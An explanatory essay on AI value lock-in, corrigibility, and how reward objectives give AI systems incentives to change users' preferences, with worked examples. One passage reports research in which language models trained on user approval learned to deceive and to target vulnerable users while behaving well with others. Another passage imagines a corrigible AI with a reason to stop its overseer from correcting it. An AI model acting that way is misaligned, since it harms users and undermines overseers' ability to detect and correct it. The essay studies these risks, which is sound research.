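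Alexander's fence is a compromise between the two. The original Gandhi sets the outer limit, and his later selves can do as they like inside it. This works well for someone who knows roughly where the danger begins. But the founders would have used their fence to protect slavery, and they would have been as sure of themselves as Gandhi was.

### Locking in only the meta-preferences

Some people accept lock-in, but only for a small core. They think most of what people value, including ideas about how to organise society, is a means to something else and should change with circumstances. They would lock in only the things people value for their own sake and the meta-preferences that govern how everything else may change. This core could include a wish for experiment and surprise, so locking it in need not produce a static world.

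In a thought experiment that supports this defence, human values move in a cycle, with a thousand years of valuing freedom and well-being followed by a thousand years of valuing slavery and cruelty. An AI could enforce the first set of values, aim halfway between the two, or follow the cycle. Few people who care about freedom would choose to follow the cycle, even though letting the future decide its own values sounds modest.

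The usual objection is that nobody is wise enough to lock in even the core. Values have changed a great deal over the past thousand years, and so have meta-preferences. If the founders had locked in the meta-preference "change our laws only as our scriptures permit", they might have protected slavery more securely than by locking in the laws themselves. Defenders can answer that the founders would have agreed with us if they had thought harder, but then the preferences to lock in are the ones they would have reached, and someone has to work out what those are.

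Real people may also lack a clear core of basic values. They are often unsure which of their values are basic and which are means to something else. An AI told to lock in only the basic ones would have to decide which those are, and a mistake would be permanent. Von Weizsäcker objects more generally to economists who rank preferences by fixed meta-preferences. He thinks they have gone back to assuming fixed preferences, one level higher up.

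### Whether an AI that is close enough will correct itself

Paul Christiano is more optimistic about long chains of change, at least for an AI's preferences. In *Corrigibility* (2017), he calls an AI corrigible if it helps people find out whether they built the right system, correct their mistakes, stay informed and remain in control. Most agents prefer to build successors that share their own preferences, so a mistake in the first agent's preferences will persist, and later agents may add more. A corrigible AI instead prefers successors that share its overseer's preferences. Even if it has misunderstood these, it can work out that the overseer would want the misunderstanding fixed.

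Suppose an AI's estimate of its overseer's preferences is off by 8 units, and each generation of AI adds 1 unit of new error. If every generation copies its predecessor's goals, the error grows from 8 to 9, 10 and 11. If every generation first removes half the error it inherited, the error falls from 8 to 5, 3.5 and 2.75, and eventually settles near 2.

Christiano calls the set of starting points from which this happens a "broad basin of attraction". Designers don't have to get an AI's preferences exactly right, only close enough that it wants correction. He compares such systems to people walking along the bottom of a ravine, where a small stumble does no harm, rather than along a balance beam. He expects the same process to limit gradual drift as people combine AIs into more powerful ones.

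The argument depends on corrigibility being easier to get right than values as a whole. Christiano thinks it is, because an AI needs only a rough understanding of people to predict that they want it to switch off when they press the off button, or that they don't want it to lie to them. He contrasts this with an AI that cooperates only because it shares people's long-term goals. If its goals differed even slightly from theirs, it would have a reason to resist them.

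He admits that the argument is informal and that some small errors would probably still push an AI out of the ravine. Corrigibility learned from examples could also fail in unfamiliar situations, so he does not count on it to guard against such failures.

It is also unclear whether a corrigible AI would correct an error in its own corrigibility. Suppose an AI grows fond of its overseer's friend and decides to help the overseer with everything unless he tries to hurt the friend. It expects the exception never to matter, and it behaves perfectly for years. But it is no longer fully corrigible, and it has a reason to stop the overseer from removing the exception. This example is hypothetical, and so, in a way, is the ravine. To settle the question, researchers would have to measure whether systems trained to accept correction become more or less willing to accept it as they redesign themselves.

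Even if Christiano is right, his argument addresses drift in the AI's preferences, not in people's own. A corrigible assistant working for 95%-Gandhi would try to satisfy 95%-Gandhi's preferences. It might warn him about the sixth pill, since it is supposed to help him make better decisions, but it would get the pill for him if he insisted.

### Lock-in that nobody chooses

People and AI systems can also drift together, because each learns from the other. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He et al., 2025) suggests that LLMs pick up opinions from their users, repeat them with apparent authority and then learn them again from users who now hold them more confidently. Lock-in, as the paper uses the term, is when a belief or value becomes dominant and persistent, whether or not anyone intended it. Every user in this loop may approve of each change in her own opinions.

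Their mathematical model has one AI and *N* − 1 people, all trying to estimate an unknown number. Each person makes noisy measurements of her own and also listens to the AI, which forms its view from everyone's reports. The AI weights each person's report by λ₁, and each person weights the AI's report by λ₂. People treat the AI as an independent source, although their own opinions are already part of what it tells them, so they count the same evidence twice. The result depends on whether

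(*N* − 1)λ₁λ₂ > 1.

The group's estimate converges on the truth if the product is 1 or less. If the product is greater than 1, the group grows ever more confident in a false answer, and the probability that it reaches the truth is zero. With 100 people and one AI, the product exceeds 1 when both weights exceed 0.1, so even people who heavily discount the AI's statements could become locked into a false answer. But Qiu and colleagues note that people may trust a source less as the group behind it grows, which would keep the product down.

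They then simulated the loop with 100 copies of a small language model, GPT-4.1-Nano. Each copy held an opinion on a topic taken from a Reddit debating forum, such as whether population decline is good for future generations. In every round, each copy consulted an "authority", another copy that had read and summarised all 100 opinions. On all four topics, opinions converged near one end of the scale, at about 0.1 or 0.9. On one topic, the average rose from about 0.5 to about 0.9. The simulation shows that the loop can produce lock-in, but the researchers told the copies to trust the authority and gave them no new outside evidence, which makes convergence much more likely than it would be among real people.

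Qiu and colleagues looked for evidence about real people in WildChat, a collection of 837,989 conversations that 167,062 users had with older OpenAI models over a year. They extracted the concepts in users' messages and measured how varied these were, concentrating on morality, politics and religion. If the loop exists, variety should fall over time, and fall faster once a new version, trained on more recent human data, replaces the old one.

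The results were mixed. On these topics, variety fell over time among users of GPT-4 but rose among users of GPT-3.5-turbo. The trend turned downwards at all three version changes covered by the data, although at one of them some other measures of variety gave no clear result. Among the most active 1% of users, after controlling for who was writing, all six measures pointed towards less variety after an update, but only two were statistically significant.

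Qiu and colleagues call this early evidence and say they don't know why variety dropped when new versions arrived. Users may have started bringing different tasks to the new models, for instance. People can also write about fewer topics without changing their minds about any of them, so a narrower range doesn't by itself indicate false beliefs or worse preferences. Qiu and colleagues propose testing the loop directly with randomised experiments, such as a browser extension that alters a chatbot's replies for some users but not others.

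## Which self's preferences should count when an AI can change them?

Anchored endorsement counts the preferences of a person's first self, and stepwise endorsement counts those of each self in turn. An AI could also count those of the person's final self, or of all their possible selves together. Carroll and colleagues compare eight such answers, starting from a case about food. Alice has health problems, so she tells her AI assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy meals. Later she tells it to ignore this and order fast food. An assistant trained to maximise her future satisfaction might learn to bring about this change of mind itself by soothing her worries about her health, much as the tenant's assistant could talk the tenant out of wanting a larger flat. Alice would end up truly satisfied, but the Alice who gave the first instruction would be horrified.

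### Scores that depend on who gives them

The standard model of an AI that acts step by step is the Markov decision process. It lists the possible states of the world and the AI's possible actions, gives the probability of each next state, and scores every step with a single reward function. Carroll and colleagues replace the single reward function with a family of them. Their dynamic-reward Markov decision process is

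*M* = ⟨*S*, Θ, *A*, *T*, *R*⟩.

- *S* is the set of states of the world, and *A* is the set of actions.
- Θ is the set of "cognitive states" the person could be in. A cognitive state θ includes anything that affects her evaluations, such as beliefs and moods as well as preferences.
- *T* gives the probability of the next state of the world and the next cognitive state, given the present ones and the AI's action.
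- *R*(*s*, *a*, *s*′; θ) is the score that a person in cognitive state θ gives to action *a* when it takes the world from *s* to *s*′.

A person in one cognitive state can score what happens while she is in another. For example, when sober, she can have a view about what her assistant should do when she is drunk.

A problem is "normatively ambiguous" if no policy is best according to every reward function the person could come to have. The designers then have to decide which of these reward functions should count. Treating the person's cognitive state as one more fact about the world doesn't avoid this decision, because they would still need to know which cognitive state's reward function to use at each step. The decision is the hard part, because once they have made it, they can rewrite the problem as an ordinary Markov decision process.

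A policy influences the person if it changes the probabilities of her possible sequences of cognitive states, compared with natural reward evolution, in which the AI does nothing. An objective creates an influence incentive if every optimal policy under that objective influences her, which means the AI scores higher by influencing her than it could without doing so.

### Bob and the conspiracy theories

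In the main example, an AI can either show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Showing them makes him a conspiracy theorist at the next step, and doing nothing returns him to his original outlook. His two selves score the actions as follows:

| Action | Original Bob | Converted Bob |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 10 | −100 |
| Show conspiracy theories | −100 | 100 |

Original Bob wants never to see this material, even when he believes in it, while converted Bob wants always to see it, even when he has stopped believing. No policy is best for both, so the problem is normatively ambiguous.

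Let *h* be the horizon, meaning the number of steps the AI plans for. Bob's state of mind is θ₀ at the start, θₜ at step *t* and θₕ at the end. Leaving out the state of the world, which never changes in this example, three simple objectives are:

- real-time reward, Σ *R*(*a*ₜ; θₜ), which scores each step by Bob's preferences at that step
- final reward, Σ *R*(*a*ₜ; θₕ), which scores every step by the preferences he ends up with
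- initial reward, Σ *R*(*a*ₜ; θ₀), which scores every step by the preferences he started with.

Over three steps, they give these totals:

| Objective | Never show | Always show |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | 10 + 10 + 10 = 30 | −100 + 100 + 100 = 100 |
| Final reward | 30 | 300 |
| Initial reward | 30 | −300 |

Under real-time reward, converting Bob scores −100 at the first step and 100 at every later one. Over *h* steps, that totals 100*h* − 200, while leaving him alone scores 10*h*. With two steps, leaving him alone scores higher, 20 to 0, but with three or more the AI converts him.

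An AI that maximizes final reward converts Bob even when there is only one step, because converted Bob looks back on his conversion and gives it a reward of 100. An AI that maximizes initial reward never converts original Bob, however long the horizon. But if Bob already believes in conspiracies when this AI starts, it will keep him that way, converting him again if he happens to recover.

A defender of the real-time result could say that Bob has one bad step and enjoys all the rest. This defense works only if 100 points from converted Bob are worth as much as 100 from original Bob, and philosophers and economists dispute whether such comparisons make sense. The comparisons can also lead to odd results. Suppose a woman ordinarily gives a score of 5 to the AI doing nothing and 0 to it influencing her. Once influenced, she gives them 25 and 20. Both selves prefer that the AI do nothing, but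 the influenced self gives higher scores to both options, so under real-time reward the AI influences her at every step except the last.

Original Bob also can't reliably protect himself by exaggerating his scores. If he scored his conversion at −10,000 to outweigh the later gains, converted Bob could raise his own scores in reply, and neither would have a reason to stop.

### Training on what users approve of

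Carroll and colleagues argue that common training methods resemble these objectives. A click reflects what a user prefers at that moment, so training a recommender system to maximise clicks over time is close to maximising real-time reward. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a language model's answers after reading them, which is closer to final reward. A model can then score higher by winning readers over, whether by flattering them, sounding authoritative or leaving out awkward facts.

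A system that learns someone's preferences once and then optimises for them over long conversations is closer to maximising initial reward. If a patient endorses unhealthy patterns of thought when he starts using a therapy chatbot trained this way, the chatbot may keep encouraging them. All these comparisons rely on simplifying assumptions, because real feedback mixes the judgements of many people in many states of mind.

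In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams and Carroll (2024) used reinforcement learning to train language models on approval from simulated users, in settings based on practical uses of chatbots. The models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive users to get positive feedback. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable to these tactics, the models learned to identify and target them while behaving appropriately with everyone else.

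Such targeting is hard to detect. If 2% of users are vulnerable, a check of conversations with 50 randomly chosen users has a 36% chance of including no vulnerable users. The researchers decided how many simulated users could be manipulated, and how, so the experiment shows that training can find and exploit existing weaknesses, but not how common they are among real people.

### How far ahead the AI plans

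An AI that maximizes real-time reward won't influence Bob if it plans only one or two steps ahead, but a longer horizon can give it an incentive to do so. Theorem 1 of Carroll and colleagues gives conditions under which this happens. It covers finite problems with two reward functions and no randomness, in which the person's reward function changes only if the AI takes a particular action in a state it can reach, and can never change back. If some policy earns a higher long-run average real-time reward after the change than any policy can earn without it, by more than a fixed positive amount ε, then real-time reward creates an influence incentive at every sufficiently long horizon.

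This happens because making the change takes a fixed number of steps and causes a fixed loss, while the benefit grows with every later step. Bob's case falls outside the theorem because he reverts when the AI stops, but the arithmetic is similar. Converting him puts the AI 110 points behind the alternative at the first step, but it gains 90 points on the alternative at each step after that.

A "myopic" objective, which maximises only the next step's score, rules out slow manipulation but still allows quick tricks such as clickbait. Clickbait attracts clicks immediately and disappoints readers later, so a recommender that looks one step ahead serves it, while one that looks further ahead may not. YouTube explored longer horizons partly for this reason.

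Influence can also score higher than doing nothing only at medium horizons. In an example from the appendix, doing nothing earns 1 point per step. Influencing the person loses 10 points at each of the first two steps, then earns 9 at the third and 1 less at each step after that. Over five steps, influence earns 4 points in total and doing nothing earns 5. Over six steps, influence leads by 10 to 6, and it stays ahead up to fifteen steps. At sixteen, it falls behind again, by 15 to 16. Designers could create an incentive to influence the person by lengthening a five-step horizon to ten, or by shortening a twenty-step horizon to ten.

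It may also be unclear how far ahead a system effectively plans. Suppose a video site always recommends the video it predicts will lead to the most watch time over the whole session. The site picks only one video at a time, but its prediction depends on what the user and the system will do afterwards. If the site keeps retraining the predictor on the results of its own recommendations, and the predictions are accurate enough, the system ends up with the same policy as an AI that plans for the whole session.

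### The reluctant poet

Initial reward can give an AI a reason to change someone, even though the person's new preferences never affect its score. Carroll and colleagues show this with an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit. In their example, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it wouldn't make him happy. He isn't pursuing it, but his AI assistant could motivate him to, and he will hate being a poet if he becomes one.

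Derek initially prefers a life of poetry to any other, so the AI pushes him into it and keeps pushing. This changes his preferences, although the AI gains nothing from the change itself. From then on, he scores his life at −10 per step. The size of this loss depends only on the numbers chosen for the example, so serving someone's initial preferences can make their later self arbitrarily miserable.

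The endorsement criterion has the same problem. Derek now ranks being a poet above his present life, even knowing he would be unhappy, so the criterion allows the change. Real-time reward does better here, because an AI using it would leave him alone.

Under final reward, the best plan is for the AI to keep Derek writing until the last step and then let him stop. His old ambition comes back, and by its standards he has had a wonderful career. If the AI instead made a new plan at each step based on what Derek wanted at the time, it would push him into poetry, stop once he hated it, and start again when his ambition returned.

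Designers could also choose one reward function, θ*, that they believe is right, and score every step by it. Carroll and colleagues call this "privileged reward", and coherent extrapolated volition is an example. It works well if the designers choose well, but that requires knowing which preferences are good. It can also change the preferences it serves. If they choose ambitious Derek's preferences as the standard, the AI turns him into a poet who no longer has that ambition.

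### Removing the gain from influence

Another approach is to stop the AI from benefiting when people change. "Natural shifts reward" scores each step by the preferences the person would have had at that point without the AI. The score is

Σ *P*(θₜ = θ | the AI does nothing) × *R*(*a*ₜ; θ),

summed over all steps and all cognitive states. Unlike initial reward, this lets the standard develop as the person grows up or changes her mind by herself. Bob would keep his original outlook without the AI, so the AI leaves him alone.

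*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) tested a similar idea on simulated users. The researchers compared an ordinary recommender with one penalized for shifting users' preferences, and scored both against three sets of preferences.

| Preferences used for scoring | No penalty | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Those users ended up with | 7.49 | 5.28 |
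| Those users started with | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| Those users would have had with random recommendations | −1.09 | 4.57 |

The ordinary recommender scored higher only when judged by preferences it had helped to form. The penalty lowered the score by about 2 points on that measure and raised it by about 6 when judged by users' original preferences. The researchers trained these recommenders with full knowledge of how the simulated users changed. When they used an estimated model of the users instead, the scores by original preferences were −1.24 without the penalty and 5.61 with it, though real users may be harder to model.

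*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar and colleagues, 2022) describes a way to remove the gain from changing a user's preferences by controlling which effects of an action count. Suppose one video brings a site 2 clicks because the user likes it and 5 more because it changes her taste, while another brings 3 clicks and leaves her taste alone. An ordinary recommender chooses the first video, by 7 clicks to 3. Under a path-specific objective, the designers treat her taste as a "delicate state" and exclude clicks gained by changing it, so the recommender chooses the second video, by 3 clicks to 2.

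To calculate this, they compare each action with a baseline action in a simulation where the user's taste varies as it naturally would, whatever the AI recommends. The AI then has no "instrumental control incentive" over her taste. Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, explain this kind of incentive by asking whether it would matter to the agent's score if the agent could set her taste separately from everything else its decision affects. It can matter only if some causal path leads from her taste to the score, and a path-specific objective leaves such paths out.

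The AI may still change people by accident. Farquhar and colleagues expect accidental changes to be harmless if the delicate state is "stable", but it wasn't stable in their own simulated recommender. Carroll and colleagues therefore include accidents in their definition of an influence incentive. If an AI is rewarded only for acting at random, its reward doesn't depend on anyone's preferences, but its objective still leads to influence if random actions change them. Derek's case is similar. He would keep his ambition without the AI, so the natural shifts reward scores poetry by that ambition, and an AI maximizing this reward pushes him into poetry.

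"Constrained real-time reward" deals with this by banning influence. The AI may use only policies that leave the probabilities of the person's future cognitive states exactly as they would be without the AI, and it picks the one with the highest real-time reward. This rule protects Bob and Derek, but in most of the examples the only policy it allows is to do nothing. It would also defeat the purpose of a tutor or a therapy chatbot, whose users want to change.

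### Giving every possible self a veto

Unambiguous desirability, the last of the eight approaches, allows influence unless one of the person's possible selves would rather the AI had done nothing. Let *V*(π; θ) be the expected total that a person in cognitive state θ gives to policy π. The policy is unambiguously desirable if

*V*(π; θ) ≥ *V*(doing nothing; θ) for every θ in Θ.

Doing nothing always passes, so the rule alone doesn't favor better policies. Carroll and colleagues therefore also require the chosen policy to be Pareto efficient among those that pass, meaning that no other passing policy is at least as good for every self and better for at least one. They call the combination ParetoUD. ParetoUD never compares one self's points with another's, which avoids the main objection to real-time reward.

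It works well for Taylor, who can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher. The AI could persuade Taylor to pursue either career. Suppose the scores are these:

| Who is scoring | Stay stuck | Become a cook | Become a teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undecided Taylor | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Taylor as a cook | 0 | 8 | 3 |
| Taylor as a teacher | 0 | 3 | 8 |

The three selves disagree about the best career, but they all rank staying stuck last. The AI may therefore encourage either career, and Pareto efficiency rules out doing nothing.

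Bob's selves have no such common ground. Each time the AI shows him a conspiracy theory, original Bob's total falls by 110 compared with doing nothing, so he vetoes any policy that might show him even one. The table below gives the results for Bob, Derek and a news reader who hasn't yet tired of clickbait. For the reader, serving ordinary news counts as doing nothing.

| Objective | Original Bob | Derek | News reader |
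|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Converts him from three steps on | Leaves him alone | Serves news, then clickbait at the last step |
| Final reward | Converts him | Makes him a poet until the last step | Serves news |
| Initial reward | Leaves him alone | Makes him a poet | Serves clickbait |
| Natural shifts reward | Leaves him alone | Makes him a poet | Serves clickbait |
| Constrained real-time reward | Leaves him alone | Leaves him alone | Serves news |
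| Myopic reward | Leaves him alone | Makes him a poet | Serves clickbait |
| Privileged reward | Depends on the chosen self | Depends on the chosen self | Depends on the chosen self |
| ParetoUD | Leaves him alone | Leaves him alone | Serves news |

ParetoUD and constrained real-time reward avoid every bad result in the table, but only by choosing inaction each time. They stop the AI from helping Derek with his greatest ambition because the unhappy poet would veto it, even though the poet will never exist if the AI respects that veto. The endorsement criterion makes the opposite mistake by ignoring the poet completely.

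Unambiguous desirability also becomes more restrictive as the AI becomes more persuasive, because every new self the AI could create gets a veto. Suppose a more persuasive AI could also make Taylor love being stuck, and this new self would score staying stuck 5 and either career 0. This self would veto both careers, so the AI could not give the career advice that a less persuasive AI could.

Designers could add selves that the person cannot become, such as a perfectly informed one. But each added self gets a veto and makes Pareto efficiency a weaker requirement, because an alternative policy would have to satisfy one more self to count as better. Leaving selves out makes the rule more permissive, but someone has to decide which possible selves don't deserve a say.

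What counts as "doing nothing" matters just as much. Suppose Bob's feed already shows him conspiracy theories, and the designers count leaving the feed as it is as inaction. Converted Bob vetoes removing them, because that would take his score from 100 to −100 at each step, so the only permitted policy is to keep showing them. A social media feed has to show something, so it has no obvious neutral baseline, and researchers who study how algorithms amplify content disagree about the right one. Carroll and colleagues call their own choice in the news example "somewhat arbitrary".

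The rule can also permit influence that looks harmful. In another example, Charlie wants to drink two units of water a day but always drinks one unit less than he aims for, so he drinks one. He scores this situation at −1. The AI can raise his target to three by making him anxious about dehydration, and he then drinks two. ParetoUD recommends this because every version of Charlie prefers drinking two units to one, but anxious Charlie scores his new situation at −5.

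This happens because the test compares two outcomes from the point of view of one self at a time. The self who aims for three units is just as anxious in both outcomes, so the anxiety cancels out and the comparison leaves out the harm of becoming him. The rule therefore protects each self from outcomes that self ranks below inaction, but not from being replaced by a more dissatisfied self.

Weaker tests require approval from fewer selves. Paul and Sunstein (2019) consider a nudge legitimate if it leaves people better off by their own judgement afterwards, which would allow Bob's conversion. The philosopher Richard Pettigrew replied that the nudge may have manipulated that judgement, and proposed that people should approve of the nudge both before and after it. Unambiguous desirability extends Pettigrew's test to long sequences of actions and to selves who never come to exist.

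Pettigrew, in earlier work on how people should make their own decisions, proposed taking a weighted average of the different selves' utilities. If original Bob gets weight *w* and converted Bob gets 1 − *w*, each step of doing nothing scores 10*w* − 100(1 − *w*), and each step of showing conspiracy theories scores −100*w* + 100(1 − *w*). The AI leaves Bob alone only if *w* is above 20/31, or about 0.65. This avoids the paralysis that results from giving every self a veto, but it again requires comparing utilities between selves, and someone has to choose *w*. Carroll and colleagues add that reconsidering the weights at every decision could lead to inconsistent plans.

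### The same numbers in a different story

Diana is tired and scrolling through bad news on her couch. Her AI personal trainer can either nudge her to exercise or leave her alone. While tired, she scores a nudge −100 and being left alone 10. A nudge energises her, and energised Diana scores a nudge 100 and being left alone −100. When energised, she wants to be nudged even when she is tired and won't welcome it.

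Diana's case has the same structure and numbers as Bob's, so real-time reward nudges her from three steps onwards, and unambiguous desirability leaves her on the couch. Many people would side with original Bob against his converted self, but with energised Diana against her tired self. If they are right in both cases, any objective that uses only the structure and the numbers must get at least one case wrong, because it treats them alike. Carroll and colleagues conclude that the mathematics of changing rewards may not be enough to identify the correct answer.

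One could reply that the model leaves out facts that distinguish the two cases, and that the scores should reflect whether Bob's new beliefs are false and whether Diana's new energy is good for her. This is reasonable in principle, but the designers would have to get this information from people whose scores already depend on their beliefs and moods. It is also unclear whether Diana's trainer should nudge her. A tired person may be right to want some peace, and overriding her wish could be paternalistic.

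The model also doesn't directly represent meta-preferences, because its reward functions score the AI's actions, not changes from one cognitive state to another. Tired Diana may wish she were the sort of person who exercises, while original Bob has no wish to become a conspiracy theorist. Carroll and colleagues suggest that letting people score such changes could help. This would distinguish Diana's case from Bob's, but the designers would still have to decide how much Diana's wish to be different should count against her 110-point preference for being left alone.

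## Does the criterion presuppose the values it was meant to supply?

Whatever separates Bob's case from Diana's seems to be a judgement about which preferences are better, and an endorsement rule was supposed to make that judgement unnecessary. The main philosophical objection to the criterion is that it cannot do so:

1. Under the criterion, the endorsement of present agents decides which preferences may come about.
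2. Present agents can be mistaken or malicious, can disagree with each other, and can be victims of manipulation.
3. An AI that is supposed to bring about only good preferences must therefore discount some endorsements.
4. To discount some and keep others, it needs a standard that separates them.
5. That standard is a standard for good preferences, which is part of value specification.

If all of this is right, the criterion depends on part of the account it was meant to replace.

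A similar problem arises in an online discussion of AI alignment, where one participant said an AI should endorse changes to its desires if they are bad and resist changes if they are good. Hardly anyone would disagree, but following this advice requires first knowing whether the desires are good.

### Whose endorsement an AI would have to discount

Suppose an AI tutors the Reid children, whose family has feuded with the Moores for generations. Without the tutor, the children will inherit the feud. The tutor could teach them in a way that lets it die out, and their mother wants this. Three other relatives want the children to go on hating the Moores. Their uncle falsely believes the Moores once poisoned the family well. Their aunt was indifferent until a rival company's chatbot spent a year feeding her stories about the Moores. Their grandfather knows all the facts, and nobody has tricked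 him, but he enjoys the hatred and wants it to continue.

The AI could handle the family's disagreement without ranking anyone's preferences, by giving everyone a veto or taking a vote. But the grandfather's veto would preserve the feud, and the mother would lose a vote three to one. Dale and Saad note that because people's preferences vary, aligning an AI with "human preferences" would probably require some procedure for combining them. Choosing a fair procedure is already a moral decision, though a smaller one than deciding what the children should want.

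The uncle is a fairly easy case. He has a fact wrong, so the AI can discount his endorsement without deciding whether hatred is bad. The aunt is a harder case because the AI needs to know which kinds of influence spoil an endorsement. The AI can object to the grandfather's preference only because of its content. The argument that the criterion presupposes values is therefore strongest for malice and weakest for factual error.

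Someone could also refuse to discount anybody. If the purpose of the criterion is to let the people alive now decide the future, the grandfather's veto is a drawback of the rule that they can accept. This position is consistent, but anyone who holds it has to give up the claim that the criterion tells good preferences from bad. Refusing to discount anybody could also do serious harm. Dale and Saad point out that humanity includes sociopaths and sadists, and that, judging by humanity's moral record, an AI aligned with human preferences could as easily cause a catastrophe as prevent one.

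### Endorsement has to be interpreted

Even an AI that discounted nobody would need to find out what people endorse. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) proved that an AI can't determine this from what people do and say without further assumptions, because people do not reliably do what serves their preferences.

They split a person's behaviour into two hidden parts: a reward function *R*, with scores between −1 and 1, and a "planner" *p*, which turns the reward function into a policy π. The planner contains all her skill, biases and weaknesses. A pair (*p*, *R*) fits the person if

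*p*(*R*) = π.

For any reward function, there is a planner that together with it produces the policy π, because we can define a planner *p* that produces π whatever the reward function is.

Take a woman called Nadia, who eats salad when she is rested and cake when she is tired. All of the following fit her behaviour perfectly:

| What Nadia wants | How she chooses |
|---|---|
| Salad when rested, cake when tired | Always picks what she wants |
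| Cake when rested, salad when tired | Always picks what she doesn't want |
| Nothing in particular | Follows a fixed habit |
| Salad, always | Picks well when rested and badly when tired |
| Cake, always | Picks badly when rested and well when tired |

Preferring simpler explanations, as scientists do, would not be enough to lead an AI to the first or fourth row, the ones most people would choose. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes a pair. Any pair that fits Nadia also yields her policy with very little extra code, so no pair can be much simpler than the policy itself. The first three rows come close to this minimum, because a programmer can build each of them from the policy in a line or two. The fourth row is a realistic account of her, with a particular kind of weakness in a particular kind of situation, so its program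 has to be longer. Reversing the sign of its reward function and making the planner pursue the opposite of whatever reward it receives produces the fifth row, which is about as simple as the fourth but has the opposite reward function.

Program length depends on the programming language, and someone could invent a language in which the correct account of Nadia is the shortest. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore state the result for "reasonable" languages and admit that nobody has settled what makes a language reasonable.

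The AI could ask Nadia, but her answer is one more piece of behaviour. The proof already allows the AI to know what she would do in every situation, including how she would answer every question. If she says over a salad that she wishes she could give up cake, she is sincere according to the fourth row, but according to the fifth she is acting against her own wishes again, because she is rested.

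The ambiguity would matter less if the AI only had to predict Nadia's behaviour. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a follow-up post, compares the problem to two scientific theories that make exactly the same predictions. No data can favour one over the other, but either can be used to make predictions. An assistant that acts for Nadia has to choose between an account on which it should clear the cake out of her kitchen and another on which it should bring her cake every day. If the right choice is worth 1 to her and the wrong one −1, choosing wrongly means a loss of 2. Tossing a coin cuts the expected loss to 1, and no strategy can guarantee a lower one. Armstrong and Mindermann draw on a general theorem that, whatever an AI does, its loss will be at least half the worst possible under some reward function it can't rule out.

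Knowing how a person deviates from perfect planning is not always enough to work out what would be best for them. People seem to discount the future hyperbolically, which means that a short delay matters much more to them when a reward is close than when it is far off. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) found that observing such an agent generally does not reveal enough about its reward function to identify the best policy for it.

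An AI may still be able to know what people want, but Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that it needs "normative assumptions", which are assumptions about people's preferences or planning that it can't deduce from observation. People make them all the time, and they must share some, since they often agree about who is being irrational. One might be that a person's calm statements are a better guide to her preferences than what she does when exhausted. This assumption is uncontroversial, but designers have to add it before *p*(X) ≥ *p*(Y) has a definite meaning, so the criterion can't be its source.

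### Filters on content

If the grandfather's preference is bad because of what he wants, designers could exclude preferences of that kind. In *Morality and the Theory of Rational Behaviour* (1977), the utilitarian economist John Harsanyi argued that social decisions should satisfy people's preferences, except those based on sadism, envy, resentment or malice, however sincerely held. He reasoned that utilitarianism rests on goodwill towards others, so it can't require anyone to help one person hurt another. Harsanyi's filter would remove the grandfather's wish but keep his other preferences.

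Applying its categories takes judgement. A badly paid worker who wants her manager's bonus cut may be envious, or she may think the bonus is unfair. Deciding between the two depends on what fairness requires. The grandfather might say that he feels loyalty to his ancestors, not malice.

Harsanyi took the filter from a moral theory, without asking people to approve it. If the tutor's designers instead relied on people's endorsement, the grandfather would vote against a rule that excludes his hatred. To overrule him, they would have to discount his vote for the same reason the filter excludes his hatred. The regress in the original argument would then become a circle, because they would be using the filter to justify itself.

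The political theorist Robert Goodin, in *Laundering Preferences* (1986), distinguished filters on the preferences that enter a collective decision from filters on the decisions that come out. An input filter for the tutor would ignore the grandfather's wish when adding up the family's preferences. An output filter would forbid the tutor to teach children to hate anyone, no matter who approves. The output filter is more practical for an AI because the AI would need to recognise only what it is teaching. It would not have to infer the grandfather's motives, a kind of inference that Armstrong and Mindermann found very hard. But an output filter still requires a judgement about content, and it covers only the outcomes that designers thought to forbid.

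A filter that avoids moral terms would be more in the spirit of the criterion. In the discussion under Armstrong's post *An overall schema for the friendly AI problems*, a commenter suggested that an agent removing inconsistencies from its morality should never make that morality less complex, so that it can't reach consistency by discarding values. Armstrong recalled proposing something similar. But another commenter imagined someone who thinks morality prescribes different behaviour towards people of different races. Dropping the distinction would make this person's morality simpler and, most people would say, better, but the rule would forbid it.

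Content filters can also exclude preferences they should admit. Dale and Saad imagine people who exclude the preferences of digital minds because of an evolved bias rather than any insight into what such minds deserve. If designers built this exclusion into a filter, it would keep out the agents who have a complaint about it.

### Criteria that judge themselves

Armstrong's post describes a fault he saw in many proposals for "friendly" AI, an older term for AI that reliably acts on good values. His list includes AIs that change their own reward, AIs that build dangerous successors, people who alter themselves to seem as happy as possible, and coherent extrapolated volition. In each case, an agent or a set of values goes on changing until, by its own standards, it needs no further change. Both good and horrible values can meet this condition, and Armstrong thinks such processes have many possible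 end points.

He adds that errors make a bad end point more likely. Suppose someone is trying to reconcile the preservation of human cultures with individual freedom. This is difficult, but dropping either value would make it easy. Once she drops one, her remaining values give her no reason to bring it back. If each round of reflection carries a 1% risk of such a loss, she has about a 37% chance of still holding both values after 100 rounds, and about 5% after 300.

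*Are there Multiple Moral Endpoints?* defines a moral end point as a point from which no further progress is possible "according to that point", which is just the kind of definition Armstrong objects to. But the post also suggests an external check, because some policies work and others fail, and anyone paying attention will abandon the failures. Its example is the Chinese government advising Cuba to adopt market reforms. Such a check can remove values that rest on false hopes about what will work, but it would not remove the grandfather's, because his method of keeping the feud going works very well.

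Kaj Sotala, commenting on Armstrong's post, doubted that values have an end point. He argued that societies have never reached one, and that if values are adaptations to people's surroundings, they will keep changing as those surroundings do. He suggested asking what the process of change should be like instead of what its final state should be. A reply to him came close to stepwise endorsement. It proposed that events should not change faster or more abruptly than people's valuations of them, so that society at any time more or less gets what it wants while turning into something else. Another commenter answered that this would not help if a single AI were going to impose its values on everything, because people would then have to make sure the imposed values were "at least somewhat acceptable", even if no ideal set exists.

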